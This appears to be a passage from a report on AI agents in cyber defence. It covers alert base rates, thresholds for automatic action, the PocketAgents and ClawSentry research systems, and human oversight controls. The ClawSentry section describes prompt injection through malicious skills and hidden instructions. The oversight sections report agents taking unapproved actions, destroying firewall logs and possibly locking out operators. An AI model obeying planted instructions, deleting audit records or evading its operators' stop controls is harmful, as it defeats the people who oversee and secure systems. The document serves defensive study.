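false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 10 of the roughly 1,010 alerts, or 1%, are real. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. An operator who saw only the detector's scores might wrongly expect nearly every alert to be an attack.

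Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because there would still be about 1,000 false alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01%, about 9% of alerts would be real, and at 0.001%, about half.

A second model could also investigate the alerts, as a central monitor does. If it confirms 95% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, about 9 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, and the share of real alerts rises from 1% to 16%. This assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If an odd file name misleads both, the second check adds little.

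MalwareTech describes organisations that switch on every detection rule and get so many alerts that an intruder can finish before an analyst reads the relevant one. The usual remedy is to automate the response, but then each false alert triggers an action against a legitimate user. This is largely why the defenders that Nyberg and colleagues tested often did more harm than good.

### When automatic action pays

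Whether a defender should act on an uncertain alert depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *L* the loss that acting prevents when there is one. If the defender acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

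which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $1,000 in lost work, while isolating it during a real attack saves $50,000. Isolation is then worthwhile on average if the probability of an attack is above 1,000 ÷ 51,000, or about 2%. For a central login server that the whole company uses, suppose a wrongful disconnection costs $200,000 and a justified one saves $500,000. The threshold rises to 200,000 ÷ 700,000, or about 29%. The same evidence can therefore justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

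The next table combines these thresholds with the false-alarm rates from the previous example.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real | Laptop (threshold 2%) | Login server (threshold 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | Don't isolate | Don't disconnect |
| 0.01% | 9% | Isolate | Don't disconnect |
| 0.001% | 50% | Isolate | Disconnect |

With a detector that has a 99% detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate, 0.1%, isolating a laptop on every alert would cost about $1 million a day in lost work and prevent about $495,000 in losses. The detector would therefore be too inaccurate to justify even isolating laptops, the cheaper action.

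The formula depends on several assumptions:

- *L* is the net saving. Even a justified disconnection disrupts work, so *L* must be the loss avoided minus the cost of that disruption. The 36% threshold for isolating the payroll server in Nyberg and colleagues' study comes from the same formula, with *C* = 2.5 and *L* = 7 − 2.5.
- The action works. If isolating the laptop stops only half of such attacks, the expected saving is much smaller and the threshold is higher.
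- The probability is accurate. A language model that reports 80% confidence may be right far less often than that, so the operator has to check its past verdicts against what really happened.
- Mistakes are separate and affordable. One wrongly isolated laptop is a nuisance, but a bad rule that isolates 5,000 at once could close the company. The cost would probably be more than 5,000 times as high, because so few people would be left to fix the problem.
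- The only choices are to act or do nothing. In practice, there may be a cheaper action.

In the invented intrusion, disconnecting the database server would stop the company's sales, while cancelling the stolen login key might interrupt only an engineer's maintenance work. If the key is the intruder's only way in, cancelling it prevents nearly the same loss with much less disruption. A central monitor that can send commands to the account system can cancel the key, but an external filter can block the connection only if the login passes through it.

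### Chismon's argument for caution

Dave Chismon, the chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's NCSC, thinks the harm caused by disruption is the main reason defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, which he published in September 2026, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

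*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises Chismon's contrast between attack and defence. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit works. The answer is usually clear, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender acts on live systems that people need for their work, so a patch can disable staff's remote access, or a firewall rule can break part of the business. Some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

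Defenders also lack a clear sign of success. If a defender blocks an address and nothing further happens, the block may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. An automated agent therefore gets little feedback on whether its decision was right. Even researchers have trouble measuring success. In the MHBench experiment, defenders that had made every server unreachable received perfect scores.

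This last difficulty is at least partly technical, so Flake's maxim overstates the contrast. Better tests of whether services still work would give a defending agent some of the feedback it lacks, but the organisation would still have to decide who may shut down a system such as payroll.

According to ITPro, Chismon describes setting up a security operations centre, the team that handles alerts, as a long and often expensive process in which the organisation has to agree policies and legal terms and then export data from live systems to a new platform. The analysis happens on that separate platform, so a mistaken verdict disrupts nothing until somebody acts on it. This makes a central monitor easier to approve than an agent with permission to change the same systems.

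The NCSC's framework for rating the risk of automating a defensive action has five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop rates as low-risk because it affects one machine and one person's work, the laptop is rarely critical, the result is easy to predict, and an administrator can reconnect it. Disconnecting the central login server is high-risk on at least the first three criteria. Its effects are also harder to predict, because few companies know every program that depends on the server.

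Reach, impact and criticality help to estimate *C* in the formula. Predictability affects how far the operator can trust that estimate, and reversibility affects how long the damage lasts. The CrowdStrike update would have scored poorly on nearly all of these criteria, although it may have seemed harmless because it was a routine change to detection data.

Chismon considers it an unsolved problem to prove that an apparently low-risk action really is low-risk. He suggests researching whether AI could analyse traffic logs to establish every route by which clients connect to a system, so that a defender could safely close the others. AI could also examine a program's code to find every network connection the program could ever make. Analysing code is harder but could be more reliable, because a log from October will not show a connection that the finance department uses only at the end of the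 year.

In the meantime, one of the low-risk uses that Chismon suggests is having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts.

### The case for acting at once

The NCSC's framework, as Chismon presents it, rates the risk of acting but not the harm that waiting can cause, which Marcus Hutchins thinks organisations underestimate. Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that many alerts should trigger an immediate response because "you can't un-ransom a network", whereas an administrator can always reconnect a computer or unlock an account.

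In credential dumping, an intruder copies login secrets from a computer's memory. Hardly anyone does this by accident, so alerts for it are seldom false. Yet many organisations have an analyst check the alert, declare an incident and pass it to another department, which discusses what to do. This can take days. Hutchins would have the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software immediately cut the computer off from both the internal network and the internet, and lock the stolen credentials so that an intruder who has already moved to another machine can't keep using them.

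Hutchins also questions whether anything an employee could do in the few minutes a fast attack takes would be worth the risk of losing the whole network, and notes that insurance rarely covers the full cost of a serious attack.

The formula can include the cost of waiting. Suppose a person will review the alert and always reach the right answer, but there is a probability *q* that the intruder will do the damage before the review ends. Acting at once is then cheaper than waiting when

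*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *qL*)

If the intruder has only a 10% chance of finishing first, the threshold for automatic action rises to about 17% for the laptop and 80% for the login server. If the intruder is certain to finish first, the thresholds return to 2% and 29%. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for automatic action, but a more disruptive action still needs much better evidence than a less disruptive one.

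On these figures, Hutchins is right about staff computers and alerts that are rarely false. The argument is weaker for shared systems, where reconnecting a machine does not undo the harm of disconnecting it. Locking an account can also be damaging if a program uses it to run an important service. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout expects defence at human speed to struggle against AI attackers, but warns that in hospitals and industrial plants a wrong response can be as disruptive as the attack. In a hospital, the damage may include harm to patients, which is hard to put into a formula based on money.

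A fixed EDR rule is enough to isolate a computer after a credential-dumping alert. A language model is more useful for ambiguous alerts, but automatic action is hardest to justify for those alerts.

Defenders can avoid some of this conflict by creating much less ambiguous evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's November advice includes placing "honeytokens", or decoy items, where no legitimate user would go. The invented company could leave a fake login key next to the real one on its web server. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to use the fake key, so any attempt would almost certainly come from an intruder or an unannounced security test. The probability of an attack could then be well above 29%, and even above 80%, which would justify disconnecting the login server automatically if nothing less disruptive would stop the intruder.

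## Who can check, limit and stop the defender

An alert from a honeytoken may justify cutting off the login server automatically, but the company still has to decide which program has permission to do that. The model that reads the alert doesn't need that permission. It could report that somebody has used the fake key, and a separate program with very limited permissions could then cut off the server. This separates judgement about what is happening from the authority to act on it.

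If a separate program carries out the model's actions, a mistaken or deceived model can do only as much harm as that program's permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving agents distinct roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote the guidance together.

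### PocketAgents and its fixed check

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a set of defending agents that investigate attacks but cannot change the network themselves. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest lists the type of alert that starts the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. The prompt contains the model's instructions for investigating. The context file describes the local network, including each machine's role and the services that normally send data.

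When an alert arrives, ordinary software picks the matching agent and gives its model read-only access to a store of security records. The model searches the records and writes a final report, which states whether it has confirmed an attack and names a target. The design then calls for three checks:

1. The report contains every required field in the right format.
2. The manifest lists the requested action.
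3. The target appears in the records that the model retrieved.

The prototype makes only the first two checks before it acts. Barbieri and colleagues made the third afterwards, using saved search results.

None of these checks establishes whether the model is right. Suppose it mistakes the company's backup service for an attacker's server. The report could be correctly formatted, request a permitted block and name a machine that does appear in the records, so it would pass all three checks and the backups would stop.

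The software also saves the model's searches and answers, and records whether each investigation ended in a completed block, a decision that there was no attack, a malformed report, a forbidden action, or an exhausted search or time budget. An operator can therefore tell whether the defence missed an attack because the model misjudged the evidence or because it left out part of the report.

### Eighteen trials

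Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small simulated company network. One looked for the connection an intruder uses to control captured machines, and the other looked for data theft. In each trial, an automated attacker scanned the network, moved between machines, contacted its control server and tried to steal files. The agents were allowed to respond only by blocking a network connection. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

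| Model | Attacks stopped by the control-connection agent | Attacks stopped by the data-theft agent | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 33 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 58 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50 seconds |

In the 13 successful trials, the attacker captured only the first host and stole nothing. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the software first prompted the model, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. In the five failures, the attacker captured seven hosts and took four files.

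Four of those failures came from malformed reports, and in the fifth the model wrongly decided there was no malware. In one of the four, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports while investigating but left the report out of its final answer, so the software did nothing. Refusing to act on an unclear report protects the network from the defender's mistakes, but it lets a real attack continue. Asking the model to resend its report in the right format might have prevented some of these failures. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, made no such error in six trials.

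In one successful trial, the network's monitoring traffic and the attacker's control traffic went to the same address on different ports. The agent asked to block only the attacker's port rather than the whole address, so the monitoring traffic could continue.

The trials are better evidence that the system can explain its failures than that it defends well. Every trial contained an attack, so the trials do not show how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. The attacker never tried to deceive the model. No trial tested a model that could act directly, so it is unclear whether the fixed check made the defence better or worse at stopping attacks.

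### ClawSentry, a supervisor for AI agents

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation where the protected system is itself an AI agent, such as a coding assistant that can run commands and edit files. The dangers include malicious "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks, and instructions hidden in material the agent reads while working.

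ClawSentry is a gateway between the agent and its tools. Before the agent first uses a skill, the gateway checks the whole skill package against fixed rules. If the result is unclear, a model that can only read the files also examines the package. When the agent later tries to run a command or use a tool, the gateway holds the action, then allows it, blocks it or defers it to a person.

Fixed rules examine every action first. Some cases are clear enough to settle at once. Reading an ordinary project file is normally low-risk, for example, while a destructive command is critical. For other actions, the gateway calculates a risk score. With the settings from the main tests, the formula is

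score = (0.40*D* + 0.25*H* + 0.15*T*) × (1 + 0.70*I* ÷ 3)

*D* is the highest of the ratings for the tool's danger, its target's sensitivity and the command's danger. *H* reflects recent risky activity in the session, *T* reflects how little the operator trusts the agent's setting, and *I* measures signs of planted instructions. With *D* = 2, *H* = 0, *T* = 1 and *I* = 0, the score is 0.95, which is medium risk. If the gateway also finds strong signs of planted instructions (*I* = 3), the score rises to about 1.6, which is high risk. The score helps determine which actions need a closer look, but particular rules can override it.

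The first level of model review compares a doubtful action with 25 known attack patterns and asks a model for one assessment. The model can raise the risk rating freely, but the gateway can lower it only with a separately validated clearance for that specific action. The model cannot overturn a definite finding made by the fixed rules.

If doubt remains, a model carries out a second level of review over several steps. It can read the agent's files and the session history, but has no tools to run commands, change files or use the network. An attacker who deceives this model therefore cannot use it to damage the computer directly, but might still persuade it that a harmful action is safe.

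The gateway also keeps a record of what it has refused. If it stops an agent from deleting a password file with one command, it tries to detect a later attempt to delete the same file with a script.

Some dangers become visible only after the agent acts, as when a web page it has opened turns out to contain hostile instructions. ClawSentry also examines tool outputs, but it does so while the agent keeps working, and it cannot undo an action already taken. It can alert the operator, who may stop the session. It can also check the agent's next action more strictly if the analysis finishes before that action arrives.

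### How well ClawSentry worked

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry with five combinations of agent software and model. SkillInject is a set of attacks through skills, including 139 that hide a malicious instruction inside a legitimate task. SkillsSafety contains 155 cases covering six kinds of risk. In the table, task success is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed while under attack.

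| Test | Attack success without ClawSentry | Attack success with it | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject, hidden attacks, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 39.55% | 2.61% | 83.78% | 83.05% |
| SkillInject, hidden attacks, other four agents | 27.74–53.91% | 6.82–14.29% | 79.22–87.01% | 64.41–84.75% |
| SkillsSafety, all five agents | 33.5–49.7% | 9.09–15.03% | 20.6–42.6% | 15.58–30.07% |

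The first row shows the best security result. The other agents let through more of the hidden attacks, and one lost almost 15 percentage points of task success. The SkillsSafety comparison is uneven, because the unprotected figures come from the benchmark's published results and the protected ones leave out cases with technical faults. That exclusion removed 34 of the 155 cases for one agent.

The gateway caused much less disruption when the skills and tasks were harmless. Agents completed 98.7% of the work, compared with 100% without ClawSentry. Much of the loss in the SkillsSafety tests came from the malicious skills themselves. In a sample of 60 tasks, an unprotected agent succeeded 50% of the time with a clean skill and 31.7% with a malicious one. Adding ClawSentry lowered the success rate with malicious skills to 25%.

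Another test shows why either the supervisor or some other part of the system needs the power to enforce the supervisor's verdicts. When the gateway blocked suspicious skills, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.6% when it only added a warning to the skill's documentation. With a warning delivered while the agent was working, 10.5% succeeded, which is only about one case more than with blocking.

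Model review was fairly rare. Across 300 test runs, the fixed rules handled 8,310 events, and the gateway made 1,036 requests for first-level model review and 114 for second-level review. These requests equal 13.8% of events, but the share of events that reached a model could be slightly lower because some may have gone through both levels. These figures exclude the 689 reviews of whole skill packages.

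Wang and colleagues did not measure the delay. If each request took five seconds, review would add an average of about 0.7 seconds per event, but the few events under review would wait much longer. Such a pause is less of a problem for a coding agent than for a website's customers.

The tests did not include attacks designed to defeat ClawSentry. The system also does not cover attacks on the model provider's interface, tampering with the model's parameters or a compromised host operating system. The operating system matters for placement because, although ClawSentry runs outside the agent, the agent sends its requests through a channel on the same computer. An intruder who controlled the operating system could presumably bypass the gateway or forge its answers.

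### Approval, review, limits and a stop control

Fixed checks limit a defender, but people have to choose the limits and deal with cases the designers did not foresee. The UK's NCSC published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the advice distinguishes between systems in which people approve actions beforehand, systems in which people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review.

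Approval before each action gives people the most control, but it causes the longest delay and takes a lot of work. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, and spending three minutes on each would take staff about 50 hours a day. If a second model first reduced the alerts to 59, the work would take about three hours. Under the heavier load, reviewers would probably approve requests without reading them properly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists this "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI.

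The Five Eyes agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one would not request approval for it.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards adds no delay, but a harmful action stays in effect until somebody notices and reverses it. Reviewers also need records that the agent cannot alter. The agencies give the example of an update agent with broad rights to change files. When a user asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both and destroys records that an investigator might need. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Reviewers of a central monitor should also check a sample of the alerts it has closed, because a monitor that misses an attack may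 take no action for them to review.

Preset limits, such as the list of actions in a PocketAgents manifest, add very little delay because ordinary software can check them almost instantly. They need to be part of the agent's access rights, because the model may misinterpret an instruction in a prompt, or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. The NCSC warns that an agent can also lose important instructions during a long task when its software shortens the record of earlier work. Sasha Slankamenac told IT-Online that an agent that should never delete infrastructure should run under an account without permission to delete anything.

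A stop control adds no delay until somebody uses it. Its value then depends on how quickly people notice a problem:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

An agent that changes 20 hosts a minute will change 100 if stopping it takes five minutes. A limit of two hosts a minute would reduce this to 10, but would also slow the response to a real attack.

The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner notes that this may involve cutting off the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as ending the program. The shutdown control should also depend on accounts and devices that the agent cannot change. In exercises by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, defending agents accidentally locked themselves out of machines, and an agent with the same kind of access could lock out its operators.

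Stopping a defender during an attack is risky too, because it leaves the network with less protection and perhaps with unfinished changes. The organisation therefore needs fixed rules or staff who can take over, and it needs to know in advance who can order the stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide this before deployment, along with who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it and reviews incidents.

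### Oversight in each placement

These controls are not equally practical everywhere. The next table shows the main difficulty with each one.

| Placement | Approval before acting | Review afterwards | Preset limits | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External filter | Practical for new rules, but far too slow for individual requests | Easy if the filter logs what it blocks | Simple, because it can only allow, block or slow traffic | Bypassing it restores service but removes the protection |
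| Embedded agent | Needs a working connection to a person | Needs copies of the logs outside the host | An agent with administrator rights may be able to remove them | Hard if the agent is hidden or out of contact |
| Central monitor | Easy, because its verdicts can go to an analyst first | Must include the alerts it closed | Depend on which tools it can use | Operators can cancel its accounts while the sensors keep recording |
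| Central agent with administrator access | Possible, but slow if it changes many hosts | Needs logs that its administrator rights do not cover | Reduce the reach that makes it useful | Operators must cancel its access to every host, and its earlier changes remain |

A central monitor is the easiest to supervise because it can do useful work without changing anything. The central agent with administrator access presents the sharpest conflict between performance and security guidance. On MHBench, it protected all 30 hosts at the lowest cost, but its permanent administrator rights on every host go against the Five Eyes agencies' advice. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

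Temporary credentials are a possible compromise. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for important actions only when an agent needs them and letting them expire when the job is done. The central agent could then access one server for ten minutes to install an approved repair, but not the other 29. It could still work on any host in turn, but an intruder who captured it would gain much less. The service that issues the credentials would need strong protection, because an intruder who controlled it could grant access to every host.

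The NCSC suggests first running autonomous agents during office hours, when staff can watch them. This is sensible for a trial, but a defending agent may be most useful at night, when no analyst is on duty.

### Hidden and disconnected agents

Hidden agents are hard to supervise because the methods that conceal them from an intruder can also conceal them from their owner. A disconnected agent cannot ask for approval or receive an order to stop. People can review its actions only after the connection returns, and only if its records have survived. AICA provides for remote control, but this too works only while there is a link.

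Cutting off the model does not always work either. It would stop an embedded agent that relies on a hosted model, but not one whose model runs on the same vehicle. Running the model on the vehicle lets the agent keep defending when the enemy jams the radio, but it also lets the agent keep making mistakes.

Preset limits are therefore the only one of the four controls that reliably works without a connection. The designers could put these limits in separate hardware or beneath the operating system, where the agent could not change them. They could also make some permissions expire unless a controller renews them. This would limit how long a faulty agent could cause damage, but an enemy could then disarm the agent by jamming the radio until its permissions ran out. For a vehicle in combat, it may be better to let a few narrow permissions continue indefinitely and have the riskier ones expire.

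### Is a read-only model too slow?

The main objection to separating judgement from authority is that a read-only model may be too slow or too weak to stop a fast intruder. The fastest PocketAgents block came 26 seconds after the first prompt. Raising the alert takes additional time, so the block would probably have come too late to stop the 27-second intrusion reported by CrowdStrike. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, also found that attacking agents tend to be more autonomous than defending ones, which often need human approval.

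But separating the model from the power to act doesn't require human approval. In PocketAgents, a fixed program carries out the model's request automatically. The model's searches and answers probably took up most of the 26 to 76 seconds, so letting the model send the command itself would save very little time. Stopping attacks that move faster than a model can read still requires fixed rules, whatever access the model has.

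The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on cyber defence offers a way to avoid the delay of waiting for a person in other cases. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", but it also recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system's state. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the two recommendations are compatible only if people can give some approvals in advance.

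The invented company could authorise its defender to kill an unfamiliar program on the web server and to suspend an engineer's login key for one hour. If the defender is wrong, the engineer waits or asks a colleague to restore the key. The company could cap suspensions at three an hour, because small reversible actions can together cause a serious outage. Disconnecting the database server would need a person's approval, unless the evidence was as strong as a honeytoken alert. Blocks that expire by themselves would make this kind of policy safer, but PocketAgents does not yet support them.

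Managers have to help write the list because security staff may not know which interruptions the business can tolerate. Slankamenac suggests accepting that perhaps 1 or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes that somebody has to reverse by hand. If the defender isolated 200 laptops in a year, that would mean two to four mistakes.

The objection that such a defender is too weak is harder to answer. A short list of approved actions cannot cover every attack, and suspending one key will not stop an intruder who has already stolen five others. The defender may need to change every password or rebuild several servers. These actions are disruptive, so a person should approve them. Quick containment can give staff time to decide, but only if it contains enough of the attack.

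The MHBench results suggest, however, that much of the broader work can be done before an attack. In an ordinary company, a read-only model could find reused passwords and unnecessary connections weeks in advance, and engineers could approve and test the fixes before making them.
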